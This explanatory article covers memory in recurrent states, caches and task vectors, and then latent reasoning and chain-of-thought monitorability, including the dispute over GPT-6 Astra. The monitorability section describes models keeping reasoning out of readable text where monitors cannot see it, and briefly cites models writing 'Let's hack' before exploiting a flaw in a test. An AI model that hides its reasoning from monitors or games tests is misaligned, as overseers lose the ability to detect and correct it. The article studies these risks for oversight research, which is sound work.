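Suppose the keys are k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0, 1), and the values are v₁ = (4, 1) and v₂ = (2, 5). The state then has the rows (4, 1) and (2, 5). Because the keys are orthogonal, a query equal to k₁ returns exactly v₁, and a query equal to k₂ returns exactly v₂.

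Now change k₂ to (0.6, 0.8). It still has length 1, but its dot product with k₁ is 0.6. The rows of the state become (5.2, 4) and (1.6, 4), and a query equal to k₁ returns

(5.2, 4) = (4, 1) + 0.6 × (2, 5),

which is the first value plus 0.6 of the second.

Nobody could find the stored values from this matrix's entries alone. The 5.2, for example, is the sum of 4 from one pair and 1.2 from the other. The matrix doesn't even determine which pairs went into it, because storing (5.2, 4) under (1, 0) and (1.6, 4) under (0, 1) would produce the same numbers. Someone who knows both keys can recover the first value exactly with the query (1, −0.75), which has a dot product of 1 with k₁ and 0 with k₂ and so returns (4, 1). But this method stops working as the state fills up. Sieberling, Runwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Triadic Linear Attention* that at most d keys of d numbers each can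 be mutually orthogonal, and that interference is inevitable beyond that.

Many newer models use the delta rule, which subtracts what the state already returns for a key from the new value and writes only the difference. In the example, the state returns 0.6 × (4, 1) = (2.4, 0.6) for k₂ before the second pair arrives, so the model writes (2, 5) − (2.4, 0.6) = (−0.4, 4.4). A query equal to k₂ now returns exactly (2, 5), but the write also changes the result for a query equal to k₁ from (4, 1) to (3.76, 3.64).

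A transformer's cache avoids this mixing by giving every token its own entries, but this takes more memory. In Sieberling and colleagues' comparison of models with about 400 million parameters, the transformer's cache used 12.6 MB per 1,000 tokens, while the state of the recurrent model Gated DeltaNet stayed at 6.3 MB. The transformer scored 41.6% on six tasks that depend on recalling details from the text, compared with 26.2% for the recurrent model. Making the recurrent model's state four times larger, by storing each value under two keys, raised its score to 31.1%.

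### Reading a recurrent state

A recurrent state can work well as a memory even when a simple probe finds almost nothing in it. In *Constant-Memory Recall*, Larson (2026) trained a small model with two state matrices to remember 32 new pairs of words per text. When given one word, the model picked its partner from the 32 candidates 99.95% of the time. Setting the first matrix to zero reduced accuracy to about chance or below, while zeroing the second made almost no difference.

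Larson then trained linear probes to recover the vector for the correct answer from what each matrix returned for a query. The average cosine similarity was at most 0.17, compared with about 0.10 for probes fitted to shuffled data. It was 0.89 for probes that read the hidden vector just before the output layer. The later layers apparently turned the stored information into a form that a linear probe could read. Larson warns that other linear readouts of the state might still succeed.

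The Jacobian lens works better because it takes those later layers into account. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) adapted it by measuring how a small change in the recurrent state, instead of the residual stream, affects the model's final vectors. They tested the resulting state lens on prompts with a known intermediate concept, scoring each lens from 0 to 1, with higher scores for ranking that concept nearer the top of the vocabulary. In Mamba-2, the state lens outscored the ordinary Jacobian lens on all six types of prompt, including order-of-operations problems (0.795 versus 0.460) and typos (0.706 versus 0.303), though it scored only 0.101 on poetry. In each of the four Mamba models, combining the two readouts was better than using the residual stream alone on at least five of the six types.

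Wang and Reid had less success changing the state. They could often get a model to name a different member of a category, but edits to an intermediate concept often didn't produce the answer that followed from the new concept. If an edit replaces Brazil with Mexico in a question about a country's language, the answer should change to Spanish. Instead, the models often output the inserted concept itself, which here would be "Mexico".

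### Editing one entry in a cache

Each token in a cache has its own keys and values, but replacing only those of a changed word may not change the model's decision. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (Li, 2026) tested this with prompts such as a policy that allows customers to cancel only pending orders, followed by the status of an order. Li changed the status from "pending" to "shipped" and replaced only that word's keys and values, but the model still acted on the old status. On a scale where 1 means the same change in the decision as rereading the whole prompt, this edit scored −0.028 in Llama 3.1 8B. Recomputing everything after the status scored 1.

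The model computed its decision while processing the prompt and stored it at later tokens, especially punctuation and line breaks. To check that these tokens held the decision and not a copy of the status, Li kept the status the same and changed one word of the policy so that the correct decision flipped. Copying the later tokens' keys and values from this run into the original run transferred essentially all of the change in the decision, while copying only the changed word's keys and values transferred none of it.

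Adding a short correction at the end of the prompt can fix the decision without recomputing the cache. If the model reasons in text before it answers, editing the status alone can also work, because the model goes back to the status while reasoning.

For the same reason, hiding an outdated record does not remove its influence. In *Positions Are Not Facts*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models a history in which Mike Mignola created the character Abe Sapien and worked for Dark Horse Comics. An update then changed the creator to Andrew Stanton, who works for Pixar. They asked who employs the creator now and who employed the creator according to the earlier records. In every case, they blocked the model's access to the old creator record and either left the later cache entries unchanged or rebuilt them with the record hidden, keeping all tokens at the same positions.

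| Model | Current questions, entries kept | Current questions, entries rebuilt | Historical questions, entries kept | Historical questions, entries rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 86.3% | 93.7% | 74.0% | 32.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66.3% | 69.7% | 80.2% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.2% | 95.7% | 82.3% | 44.8% |

The kept entries helped the model answer questions about the past because it had computed them while the old record was still visible. They also seem to have interfered with answers about the present, at least in the two Qwen models. Removing a model's access to a fact therefore also requires rebuilding the later entries.

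Hiding too much can remove information the model still needs. When one record gave a duration as 12 hours and a later one changed it to 18 "in the earlier unit", hiding the whole first record also hid the word "hours". Six of eight models then gave fewer complete answers because they got the unit wrong or failed to stop writing. Hiding only the number 12 preserved all 60 answers in every model.

### Information in the cache that the model does not use

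A cache can also contain information that the model rarely retrieves. Wu and Shomali (2026), in *Written as a Record, Read as an Address*, gave models descriptions such as "Box F has the needle", followed by an instruction to swap the contents of two boxes. They then hid the descriptions and asked what was in one of the boxes. Only the swap instruction was still visible. It named no items, but the model had computed the instruction's keys and values after reading the descriptions.

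The original models answered at most 6% of these questions correctly. Wu and Shomali then trained a small LoRA adapter that was active only while the model read the question and answered it, so it could not change the cache. With the adapter, accuracy rose to 75–100%. An adapter trained on the same examples with nothing hidden never got above 25%. The information must have been in the cache, though the adapter may have to infer it from traces rather than look it up.

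The unmodified model does use the instruction's cache entries, but mainly to select which other entries to attend to. In one test, the prompt set b to 18 and c to 20, then gave the instruction a = b + 1, so a should be 19. Wu and Shomali replaced that instruction's keys and values with those from a run where the instruction was a = c + 1. The model then answered 21 in 64% of cases, compared with 1% before. When they also hid the line that set c to 20, the model never answered 21.

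These results seem to conflict with Li's, in which the model computed its decision in advance and made little use of the original field. The difference may lie in the tasks, since Li's prompts required a decision, while Wu and Shomali's mostly required a value the model could look up. Li also found that a field's own keys and values matter more when the answer is nearly the exact content of the field.

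### Words that rearrange to fit a prompt

Context can also change how a model represents familiar words. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), assigned unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" to the points of a grid. They then took a random walk between neighbouring points on the grid and recorded the word at each step. They gave Llama 3.1 8B only the resulting list of words and had it predict the next one, which could be any neighbour of the last.

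The researchers averaged each word's activations over its recent appearances and applied PCA. With a short list, the averages showed no sign of the grid. As the list grew, they formed a grid-like arrangement that matched the researchers' grid. In another test, the researchers arranged the words in a ring with "apple" and "orange" on opposite sides. The representations of these two words were still close together in layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but nearly opposite by layer 26.

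Park and colleagues measured the match with the Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between the vectors of neighbouring words:

E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖², over all neighbouring pairs i and j.

For three words in a row, placing them at 0, 1 and 2 on a line gives an energy of 1 + 1 = 2. Swapping the last two gives 4 + 1 = 5. In the model, the energy reached its lowest point shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. (The energy would also be zero if all the words had the same vector, but the words stayed clearly separated.)

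The model's accuracy rose slowly at first and then quickly, which a simple copying rule does not explain. A model could succeed at this task by copying, since any word that has followed "apple" before is a valid answer after "apple". On a grid of 25 words, this strategy would already work about 98% of the time after 100 words.

The new arrangement does not always replace the old one. When the researchers put the days of the week in a scrambled ring, the two strongest principal components still showed the normal order of the week, and the scrambled ring appeared in the third and fourth. The model still learned to follow the scrambled order. A plot of only the first two components would not have shown the structure the task depended on.

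It is less clear that the model infers a map and then uses it. Words next to each other in the list are also neighbours on the grid, so blending each word's vector with those of recent words could bring neighbours' vectors closer together. In a preliminary experiment, Park and colleagues found that changing the vectors along the main components affected the model's accuracy. This suggests that the arrangement plays some part in the predictions, whatever produces it.

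### Task vectors

Given the prompt "hot → cold, tall → short, early →", a model should answer "late". Several groups found in 2023 and 2024 that a single vector can encode much of such a task. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) describes the two main versions, task vectors and function vectors. Researchers extract both kinds from one run and insert them into another.

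To extract a task vector for opposites, a researcher can record the activation at the final arrow in a middle layer and average it over many prompts with different pairs of opposites. The researcher then gives the model only "heavy →", with no examples, and inserts the vector at the same place. If the model answers "light", this form of patching has transferred the task without the particular examples.

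Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) argue in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* that most such methods lack a clear definition of what they extract. They trained small transformers on sequences from a known set of tasks, such as rolls of differently weighted dice. They define the vector for task k as the difference between the average activation on that task and the average over all tasks, in the limit of a very long sequence. After a shorter sequence, the activation is approximately

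h = μ + Σ βₖθₖ + ν,

where μ is the overall average, θₖ is the vector for task k and ν depends on the latest token. The weights βₖ add up to 1 and approximate the probability of each task, given what the model has seen so far.

For example, suppose a die is equally likely to be fair or loaded, and the loaded die rolls a six half the time. The chance of two sixes in a row is 1/36 with the fair die and 1/4 with the loaded one, so after two sixes the probability that the die is loaded is 0.9. The activation should then contain 0.9 of the loaded die's vector and 0.1 of the fair die's. A task vector taken from a short or ambiguous prompt may therefore be a mixture of several tasks.

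Yan and colleagues also tested tasks outside the training set. A model trained on enough different tasks could often handle these, but it represented them along directions almost perpendicular to all the task vectors it had learned, so adjusting the mix of known task vectors would not reproduce that behaviour. Some tasks have no task vector. When the researchers hid long strings of balanced brackets among random tokens, the activations never settled into a stable form, because no short summary of the text could capture the bracket structure.

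In 12 pretrained language models, task information from the prompt was concentrated in the middle layers. One model's mixture of vectors for different personas also changed with the evidence in the prompt, much as the theory predicts. But the close match to exact probabilities was found mainly in small models trained on artificial data.

### Context as a temporary change to the weights

There is an exact formula for a weight change that would have the same effect as a piece of context. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, consider a block in which attention passes a vector to a feed-forward layer with the weight matrix W. Let a be attention's output for a token without the context, and a + δ its output with the context. They look for a change to W that makes the layer respond to a as it would normally respond to a + δ. The smallest such change is

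ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖².

Suppose W has rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), a = (2, 0) and δ = (0, 1). With the context, the layer computes W(2, 1) = (4, 1). The formula gives ΔW with rows (1, 0) and (0.5, 0), so W + ΔW has rows (2, 2) and (0.5, 1). Multiplying a by this new matrix also gives (4, 1).

This is a rank-one change, like a ROME edit, but it depends on a and δ, so the change is different for each token. The formula requires a to be nonzero. Real transformers add each layer's output to the residual stream, so Dherin and colleagues need a more complicated version for them, with an extra vector term.

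The model never computes ΔW, so an inspector won't find the altered matrix in memory. The result shows only that two calculations have the same output, and calculating ΔW requires running the model with the context first. Dherin and colleagues show that the changes from successive tokens can be written as steps of gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, but they acknowledge that this is true of any sequence of additive changes. The comparison with learning is more meaningful for linear attention with specially chosen weights, where reading a set of examples is exactly equivalent to one training step on a regression problem.

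### Models that update weights as they read

In other models, the weight update actually happens. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) explains that the delta rule is equivalent to one step of gradient descent on the error ½‖Sk − v‖², where Sk is what the state returns for the key k. In the earlier example, the state returned (2.4, 0.6) for k₂ when it should have returned (2, 5), and the update corrected the difference. So we can think of the recurrent state as the weights of a small layer that trains on each token as it arrives. Researchers call these "fast weights", as opposed to the slow weights learned in ordinary training.

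Some architectures extend this to larger parts of the network. Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review several in *Memory for Large Language Models*. Titans and TTT-E2E change parameters while the model is in use, and Titans adjusts how much it writes based on how surprising the input is. In-Place TTT updates weights in the feed-forward layers, and Nested Learning updates different modules at different speeds. Zhoubian and colleagues list the main risks as drift, instability and a mismatch between the objective used for the updates and what the model needs to remember.

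Zhoubian and colleagues classify memory by how a model stores it, when it changes and how long it lasts, since the distinction between persistent weights and temporary activations is no longer enough for these models. This matters for inspection because an analysis of the published weights describes only the starting point. To study what information the model held at a particular moment, a researcher would also need a copy of the weights from that moment, or the input to recreate them.

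### Images in the cache

Vision-language models usually place the image before the question. Tokens can attend only to what came earlier, so the image's keys and values don't depend on the question and can serve as a record of what the language model received from the picture. Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) studied this record in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*. The values contained enough information to outline objects and find matching points in two pictures. In LLaVA-OneVision 7B, how well the values could be used to outline objects improved until about the middle of the network and then dropped steeply.

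The model often failed to use this information. In one test, it had to choose which of two pictures had the same art style as a third. It answered 53.8% of the questions correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers also averaged the image values for each picture and chose the option with the more similar average. This comparison was right 81.1% of the time. It was right and the model wrong on 33.3% of the questions, and the reverse happened on 6.0%. On two other kinds of question, the comparison was right and the model wrong in 18.5% of cases for visual similarity and 7.5% for matching points.

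In the later layers, some image keys were almost the same for every picture. Stopping text tokens from attending to these keys in the last ten layers raised the score on a test of whether the model reports objects that aren't in the picture from 78.1 to 81.2, but blocking similar keys in early layers made the model much worse.

A user can also change the image's representation by putting text before the image. For nighttime highway pictures, a sentence describing the time and place raised the score for outlining objects from 63.4 to 68.2, while an incorrect description lowered it to 62.1. For most other tasks, the improvement was less than one point.

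### How visual training changes the use of text

Training on images can also change how a model connects items in ordinary text. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on lists such as "red circle, green triangle", followed by an item for each shape. The model then had to name the item that belonged to "red". It could do this by matching the words themselves (symbolic binding) or by using their place in the list (positional binding).

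A model trained only on text with up to eight objects averaged 37.2% accuracy on longer lists. Buzeta and colleagues then trained it on pictures of the objects, and later on a mixture of pictures and text, still with no more than eight objects. Its accuracy on longer text lists rose to 69.5%. To find out why, they patched in activations from a second prompt, built so that relying on position and matching the words would lead to different answers. The text-only model relied almost entirely on position, while the model trained on images mostly matched the words. The researchers think images discourage relying on position because objects in a picture have no fixed order.

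Pictures also take up many more tokens than words, so the model may have benefited just from longer inputs. Adding meaningless tokens to the text-only training raised accuracy, but only to 57.5%. The pattern is weaker in commercial-scale models. On a similar two-step task, Qwen3's vision versions scored 63.5% and its text versions 48.2%, but Qwen2's vision and text versions scored nearly the same.

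### When the image and stored knowledge disagree

A picture of a blue strawberry in a model's context conflicts with the knowledge in its weights that strawberries are red. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) uses such pictures to study how five vision-language models choose between the two sources. The models usually answered correctly when asked what colour the object was in the picture. When asked what colour it usually is, they were right over 90% of the time with a normal picture, but only 17.7–55.7% of the time with a recoloured one. In most of the errors, they gave the colour in the picture.

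The researchers then looked at pictures for which a model had answered both questions correctly. They copied activations between the two runs and found that 2.5–4.8% of attention heads had an unusually large effect on the answer. When they set the heads that favoured the requested source to zero, 68–96% of the answers about the usual colour changed to the colour in the picture, but only 0.8–7.5% of the answers about the picture changed. The models therefore seem to need these heads to answer from stored knowledge, but not to report the colour in the picture.

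Part of this difference may arise because the researchers found the heads by comparing two questions about the same picture. When they instead changed the picture but not the question, removing the heads found this way altered 1.8–40.6% of answers about the picture. Reporting what is in the picture was still more robust, but by a smaller margin.

In counting tasks, models often answer from stored knowledge instead of the picture. *CounterCount* (2026) tested 16 vision-language models on pictures in which something had an unusual number of parts. Accuracy fell from 91.6% on normal pictures to 49.5% on these, and most wrong answers gave the usual number. One possible reason counting differs from colour is that a colour is obvious at a glance, while counting requires looking at several parts of the picture. Directing the models' attention to the relevant areas did shift their answers toward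 what the picture showed. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that examples in the prompt can also help, which would be hard to explain if the models could not see the evidence.

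## What is lost when reasoning moves from text into hidden states?

When a model writes out its reasoning, the text becomes part of its context. The cache holds keys and values for the model's own words as well as for the prompt, and a person can read those words without a probe or a lens. Developers oversee models by using an automated monitor to read the chain of thought and flag signs of misbehaviour, which people can then review or block. Latent reasoning removes some or all of the text the monitor needs.

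### Why long reasoning has to be written down

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain why a transformer needs the text for long reasoning. Each layer can use what lower layers computed at the same position or earlier ones, but it can't use anything from higher layers. In a model with L layers, a calculation can therefore take at most L steps in a row before the model has to output something. The only way to get a result from the top layer back to the bottom is to write a token and read it as input. With n tokens of reasoning, the longest possible chain of steps is

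(n + 1) · L.

A model with 100 layers can take up to 100 steps in a row without writing anything, and up to 100,100 if it first writes 1,000 tokens.

Some tasks need fewer sequential steps than they seem to. Adding 200 numbers one at a time takes 199 steps, but adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on, takes eight rounds. A transformer can do the additions within each round in parallel. The length of a written solution therefore doesn't show how much of it the model needed to write.

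Korbak and colleagues distinguish between tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning (necessity) and tasks where it doesn't need to but tends to anyway (propensity). Necessity is the better basis for monitoring, because a change in training could remove a tendency. Nobody knows how much of the misbehaviour monitors have caught so far was visible only because of this tendency. It is also unclear whether the most serious harms require long reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think many do, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, but some dangerous actions may take very little thought.

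Even when a model needs to reason in text, the text might contain only the harmless-looking part of its reasoning, while the rest stays in the activations. The words could also mean something different to the model than to a reader, although current models mostly use words as people do because they learned from human writing.

A chain of thought is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. It is monitorable if a reader can learn something they need to know from it, such as whether the model is about to cause harm. A chain of thought can be monitorable without being fully faithful. For example, some models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test, which is enough for a monitor even if the text does not explain how the model found the flaw.

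### Feeding vectors back instead of words

Writing a token discards most of what the model has computed. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so one token can convey at most about 16 bits. The model chooses that token using a vector of 768 numbers, which takes up 12,288 bits at 16 bits per number. Much of that capacity may go unused, but some of the detail lost is useful. If the vector gives "left" a 51% probability and "right" 49%, the word "left" doesn't show how close the choice was.

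Coconut, a method from 2024, skips the conversion to a token. After reading the question, the model takes the last layer's vector at the last position and uses it directly as the next input:

z₁ = h(question),  z₂ = h(question, z₁),  z₃ = h(question, z₁, z₂), …

Here h stands for a full pass through the model. Researchers call each z a continuous thought or latent thought. After a fixed number of these thoughts, the model writes its answer.

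Coconut's training starts with written solutions and gradually replaces their steps with hidden-state thoughts. In a three-step solution, it first replaces step one, then steps one and two, then all three. Training scores only the remaining text, so the thoughts can take any form that helps the model produce that text. CODI, a 2025 method, instead has the same model solve each problem both with written steps and with thoughts. It trains the model to reach a similar internal state just before the answer in both cases.

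In a model with L layers, K hidden-state thoughts allow the same (K + 1) · L sequential steps as K written tokens, so long reasoning no longer has to appear as text. Accuracy can also be about as good. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on GPT-2 small in which CODI, which reasons in hidden states, solved 41.8% of a set of school arithmetic problems and a version that wrote its steps solved 41.9%.

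### Can the thoughts be read?

*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) argues that latent thoughts are compressed versions of written steps. In models of up to 8 billion parameters, the researchers recorded the last layer's vector at the end of each written step and averaged the few latent thoughts that roughly corresponded to that step. They then trained a linear map to turn the averaged thought into the written step's vector. The map raised the cosine similarity between the two by 0.61 over the unmapped thoughts. When the researchers applied the model's own output layer to the thoughts, as in the logit lens, the top token matched the written step 38% of the time.

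The improvement in similarity is hard to interpret. In a plot of the two sets of vectors, the thoughts and the written steps formed separate groups, and the map moved one group onto the other. This shift alone can raise the similarity a lot, even if the map doesn't match each thought to its own step. Pairing thoughts with steps from different problems would show how much of the 0.61 comes from the shift.

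Chang and colleagues also changed the thoughts and counted how often the model's answer changed.

| Change to the thoughts | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Remove all of them | 10.7% |
| Keep only the first | 8.7% |
| Rotate an early thought toward the answer | 21.5% |
| Move an early thought one step along the gradient | 24.1% |
| Substitute the thoughts from another problem | 2.5% |

The two edits to an early thought had the largest effects. The gradient step raised the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.02, making the answer about 2.8 times as likely. The thoughts can therefore influence what the model writes. But the researchers calculated both edits from the answer they wanted, so the results don't show what the thoughts normally contribute.

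Removing all the thoughts changed only 10.7% of answers. Keeping the first thought and removing the rest still changed 8.7%, although Chang and colleagues describe the early thoughts as "critical causal hubs".

They also interpret the substitution experiment as a transfer of reasoning plans, because substituting latent thoughts moved the model toward the other problem's answer in 48.3% of cases, compared with 30.0% for written reasoning. However, substituting written reasoning changed 95.0% of the answers, while substituting latent thoughts changed only 2.5%. The models evidently depended far more on written reasoning than on latent thoughts.

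### Do the patterns come from the mechanism?

Aswal and colleagues tested whether patterns in latent thoughts come from feeding vectors back into the model, as earlier researchers had supposed. They trained versions of GPT-2 small on two kinds of task and repeated the main experiments with a Llama model of about a billion parameters.

One task gives the model made-up facts, such as "Every wug is a dax", "Every wug is a fep" and "Every fep is a zib", and asks whether Tim, who is a wug, is a zib or a lom. The Coconut paper had reported that the model's thoughts explore several paths at once, like a search that considers every category one step away, then every category two steps away. An early thought would favour both "dax" and "fep", and a later one would settle on "zib".

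The other task was school arithmetic. The CODI paper had reported intermediate results in the model's decoded thoughts and concluded that the model uses those thoughts as a scratchpad.

For comparison, Aswal and colleagues trained two matched controls, models that differ from Coconut in one respect:

- The pause-token model follows the same stages of training, but has the same learned tokens for every problem where Coconut has thoughts. It feeds nothing back.
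- The mixed-order model feeds its thoughts back as Coconut does, but 30% of the time its training uses examples from a different stage.

Coconut showed the search pattern, but so did the pause-token model. In the mixed-order model the pattern was reversed, with strong candidates early that faded at greater depth. The pattern therefore depends more on training order than on feedback. The probabilities were also concentrated on categories that led to the right answer, whereas a real search would keep wrong candidates open too.

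The arithmetic results were similar. Decoding the pause-token model's hidden states gave correct intermediate results more often than decoding CODI's. In all the models, the order of the thoughts quickly stopped matching the order of the written steps, which is evidence against the thoughts working as an orderly scratchpad.

These controls don't show whether the models ignore their thoughts, so Aswal and colleagues removed the thoughts at test time and measured accuracy again.

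| Model | Graph task | Thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 79.0% | – | 41.9% | – |
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, mixed order | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Pause tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

On the graph task, which uses made-up categories, Coconut did just as well without its thoughts, even though they contained a readable pattern. On arithmetic, it lost almost four-fifths of its correct answers without them.

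Most of Coconut's loss when its thoughts are removed probably comes from losing the computation in them. Some could come from the unfamiliar format, since Coconut had learned to answer after a run of thoughts. But removing the tokens from the pause-token model is a similar disruption, and it lowered the score by only 5 points, compared with 28 for Coconut. The mixed-order model did better on arithmetic without its thoughts, so the thoughts must have affected its answers, mostly for the worse.

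Removing a thought may also leave the output unchanged even if the thought matters, because another part of the model may compensate. Aswal and colleagues checked for this by patching activations from a run on one problem into a run on another with a different answer. On the graph task, copying the thoughts did almost nothing to restore the first problem's output, while copying the prompt's activations restored much of it. This agrees with the removal test, so it is unlikely that compensation was hiding the thoughts' contribution. On arithmetic, in Coconut, its mixed-order version and CODI, copying all the thoughts together restored the first problem's output better than any other change tested.

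They conclude that influence is a matter of degree and tends to be concentrated in a few directions within each thought. Thoughts with little influence barely changed from one step to the next, while more influential ones changed in a more structured way.

The two studies conflict less in their measurements than in their conclusions. Chang and colleagues' 10.7% also suggests that latent thoughts matter for some answers but not for most. Coconut's loss on arithmetic was large, and the difference could come from model size, the tasks or the measure, since a changed answer is not always wrong. But the controls undermine the inference that a model uses these vectors to reason because a simple readout finds the reasoning steps in them. Aswal and colleagues recommend treating latent thoughts as "hidden computation, not hidden explanation".

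Latent visual reasoning, a topic at the 2026 computer vision conference CVPR, applies the same idea to images. A vision-language model is trained to produce, between stretches of text, hidden vectors close to the visual tokens for the relevant parts of the image. A reader could compare these vectors with the image to see which part they resemble. As with Coconut, a resemblance would not show that the model used the vectors, so the same controls and interventions are needed.

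### Running the same layers again

Recurrent depth is another way to reason with less text. The model runs some of its layers several times before it writes each token, and researchers also call such a model a looped transformer. If a model has four layers at the start, 20 in the middle and four at the end, running the middle ones three times gives

4 + 3 × 20 + 4 = 68

layers of computation from 28 layers of weights. Coconut adds extra positions between the question and the answer, while looping adds steps at every position, including those where the model writes ordinary text. It also doesn't require written solutions for the model to compress.

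Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) gives some of the clearest measurements of how moving reasoning into hidden states affects a language model's written reasoning. Inkling 2 Mini runs its middle layers three times per token. The company also trained a research version that can run with different numbers of loops, so it could compare loop counts without changing the weights.

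The researchers measured the model's no-CoT time horizon, which is how long a person would need for the hardest tasks the model could do without a chain of thought. It rose from 16 seconds with one pass to 37 seconds with three. On a test of step-by-step reasoning, performance kept improving up to ten loops, twice as many as in training. With more loops, the model's written reasoning became shorter but remained legible. Tests of sabotage by AI agents showed no upward trend.

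Looping, which runs the same weights repeatedly, did not improve scores on tests of factual knowledge. This fits the idea that facts are stored mainly in the weights, since looping adds computation but no storage.

How far looping can go is still uncertain. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) describes a failure it calls latent overthinking, in which later loops overwrite correct intermediate results and even undo finished solutions. Its remedy, InfiLoop, keeps a running summary of earlier states and learns how much of each new update to accept. The paper reports that a 7-million-parameter model using InfiLoop solved 97.9% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles and was still improving after 20,000 effective steps.

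None of those steps produces any text. The result shows that a very large number of loops can be useful when the architecture protects earlier results. But a Sudoku solver is far from a general language model, and it does not need monitoring for bad intentions.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

At the start of September 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its new model, GPT-6 Astra. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes the reaction. "Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in hidden states that people can't read. Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent AI safety researcher, said that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Some critics objected to even a small step in this direction because they wanted a norm that no company trades readable reasoning for performance.

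Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not deny that Astra uses recurrence, but replied that the depth of its computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. Fortune (2026) reports that he and several colleagues accused *The Information* of causing undue alarm, on the grounds that they had limited the looping.

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's number of layers, so this example uses a made-up figure to show what the statement implies. If GPT-4 could take 120 steps in a row per token, Astra could take at most 240 per token, or about 240,000 steps by writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning. Very long chains of reasoning would therefore still have to pass through text. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* adds that a looped transformer, unlike a classic recurrent network, has no hidden state that accumulates without limit over a whole text.

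A limit on a model's depth only partly determines how much of its reasoning a monitor can see. Two models with the same number of layers can differ greatly in how much they accomplish in one pass, and a better-trained model may solve in 100 steps a problem that another could solve only with written notes.

OpenAI's own tests showed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessors. Its system card, the document that reports a model's safety tests, states that the chain of thought contained less evidence of misbehaviour. One of its measures is controllability, the share of cases in which a model follows instructions about how to write its reasoning. A low score is reassuring, because a model that can't control its reasoning text probably can't disguise it either. In March 2026, OpenAI had found scores of 0.1% to 15.4% across 13 reasoning models. For chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens,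 the system card gives Astra a score of 60.9%. Two earlier models, GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 1.7% and 16.1%. (The March figures are not restricted to that length, so the two sets are not directly comparable.)

The UK AI Security Institute also found that Astra could do much more mathematics without written reasoning than earlier GPT models. It warned that the estimate might be too high if test problems had appeared in the training data.

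The system card also reports a more encouraging result. When researchers gave Astra an additional mathematics problem that it had to reason about in text, a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions detected this every time. This illustrates the distinction between necessity and propensity, because monitoring was more reliable when the model needed to write out its reasoning than when it did not. Pachocki acknowledged in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that developers can rely on chain-of-thought monitoring less and less.

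Raschka, who has written a textbook on building language models, argues that nothing published so far shows that looping caused the decline. Reusing layers adds hidden computation before the next token, but so does adding ordinary layers, and neither prevents a model from writing its reasoning. A stronger model may write less because it makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. Raschka's article gives the example of GPT-5.6 Luna, which needed 80% more tokens than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance, though nobody had concluded from this that Sol was less interpretable.

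As Raschka says, the decline has several possible causes, and Astra's results alone can't separate them. But in the Inkling experiment, more loops increased what the model could do without text even though its weights were fixed. Looping can therefore contribute to such a decline, but we don't know how much it did so in Astra. To find out, OpenAI would need to compare Astra with a similar model trained without loops, much as Aswal and colleagues compared Coconut with their pause-token model.

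Pachocki and Greenblatt, who are on opposite sides of this dispute, had earlier agreed on what developers should report. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that both co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* recommends that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. If a developer releases a model whose new architecture makes its reasoning unreadable, the paper suggests that the developer explain the decision in the system card. Constantin adds that under the European Union's code of practice, a monitorability evaluation becomes part of a report to the EU's AI Office.

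### Less text without a new architecture

Models may need less written reasoning even if no developer adopts latent thoughts or loops. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines how monitorability depends on pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text), architecture, reinforcement learning and training on data written by other models.

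As proxies for monitorability, the researchers measured what a model can do without a chain of thought and how well it can control the chain of thought it writes. Some architectural changes and lower perplexity after pretraining improved reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase control over the chain of thought.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If p₁, …, p_N are the probabilities that it gives to the N tokens that actually come next, then

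perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ).

If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had given each a probability of 0.25. Lower perplexity is better, and the purpose of pretraining is to reduce it.

A plausible reason for the link is that human writing often skips steps. If a textbook states a problem and immediately gives the result, a model can predict the result well only by doing the intermediate work in its activations. Training the model to predict such text better then also trains it to reason without writing.

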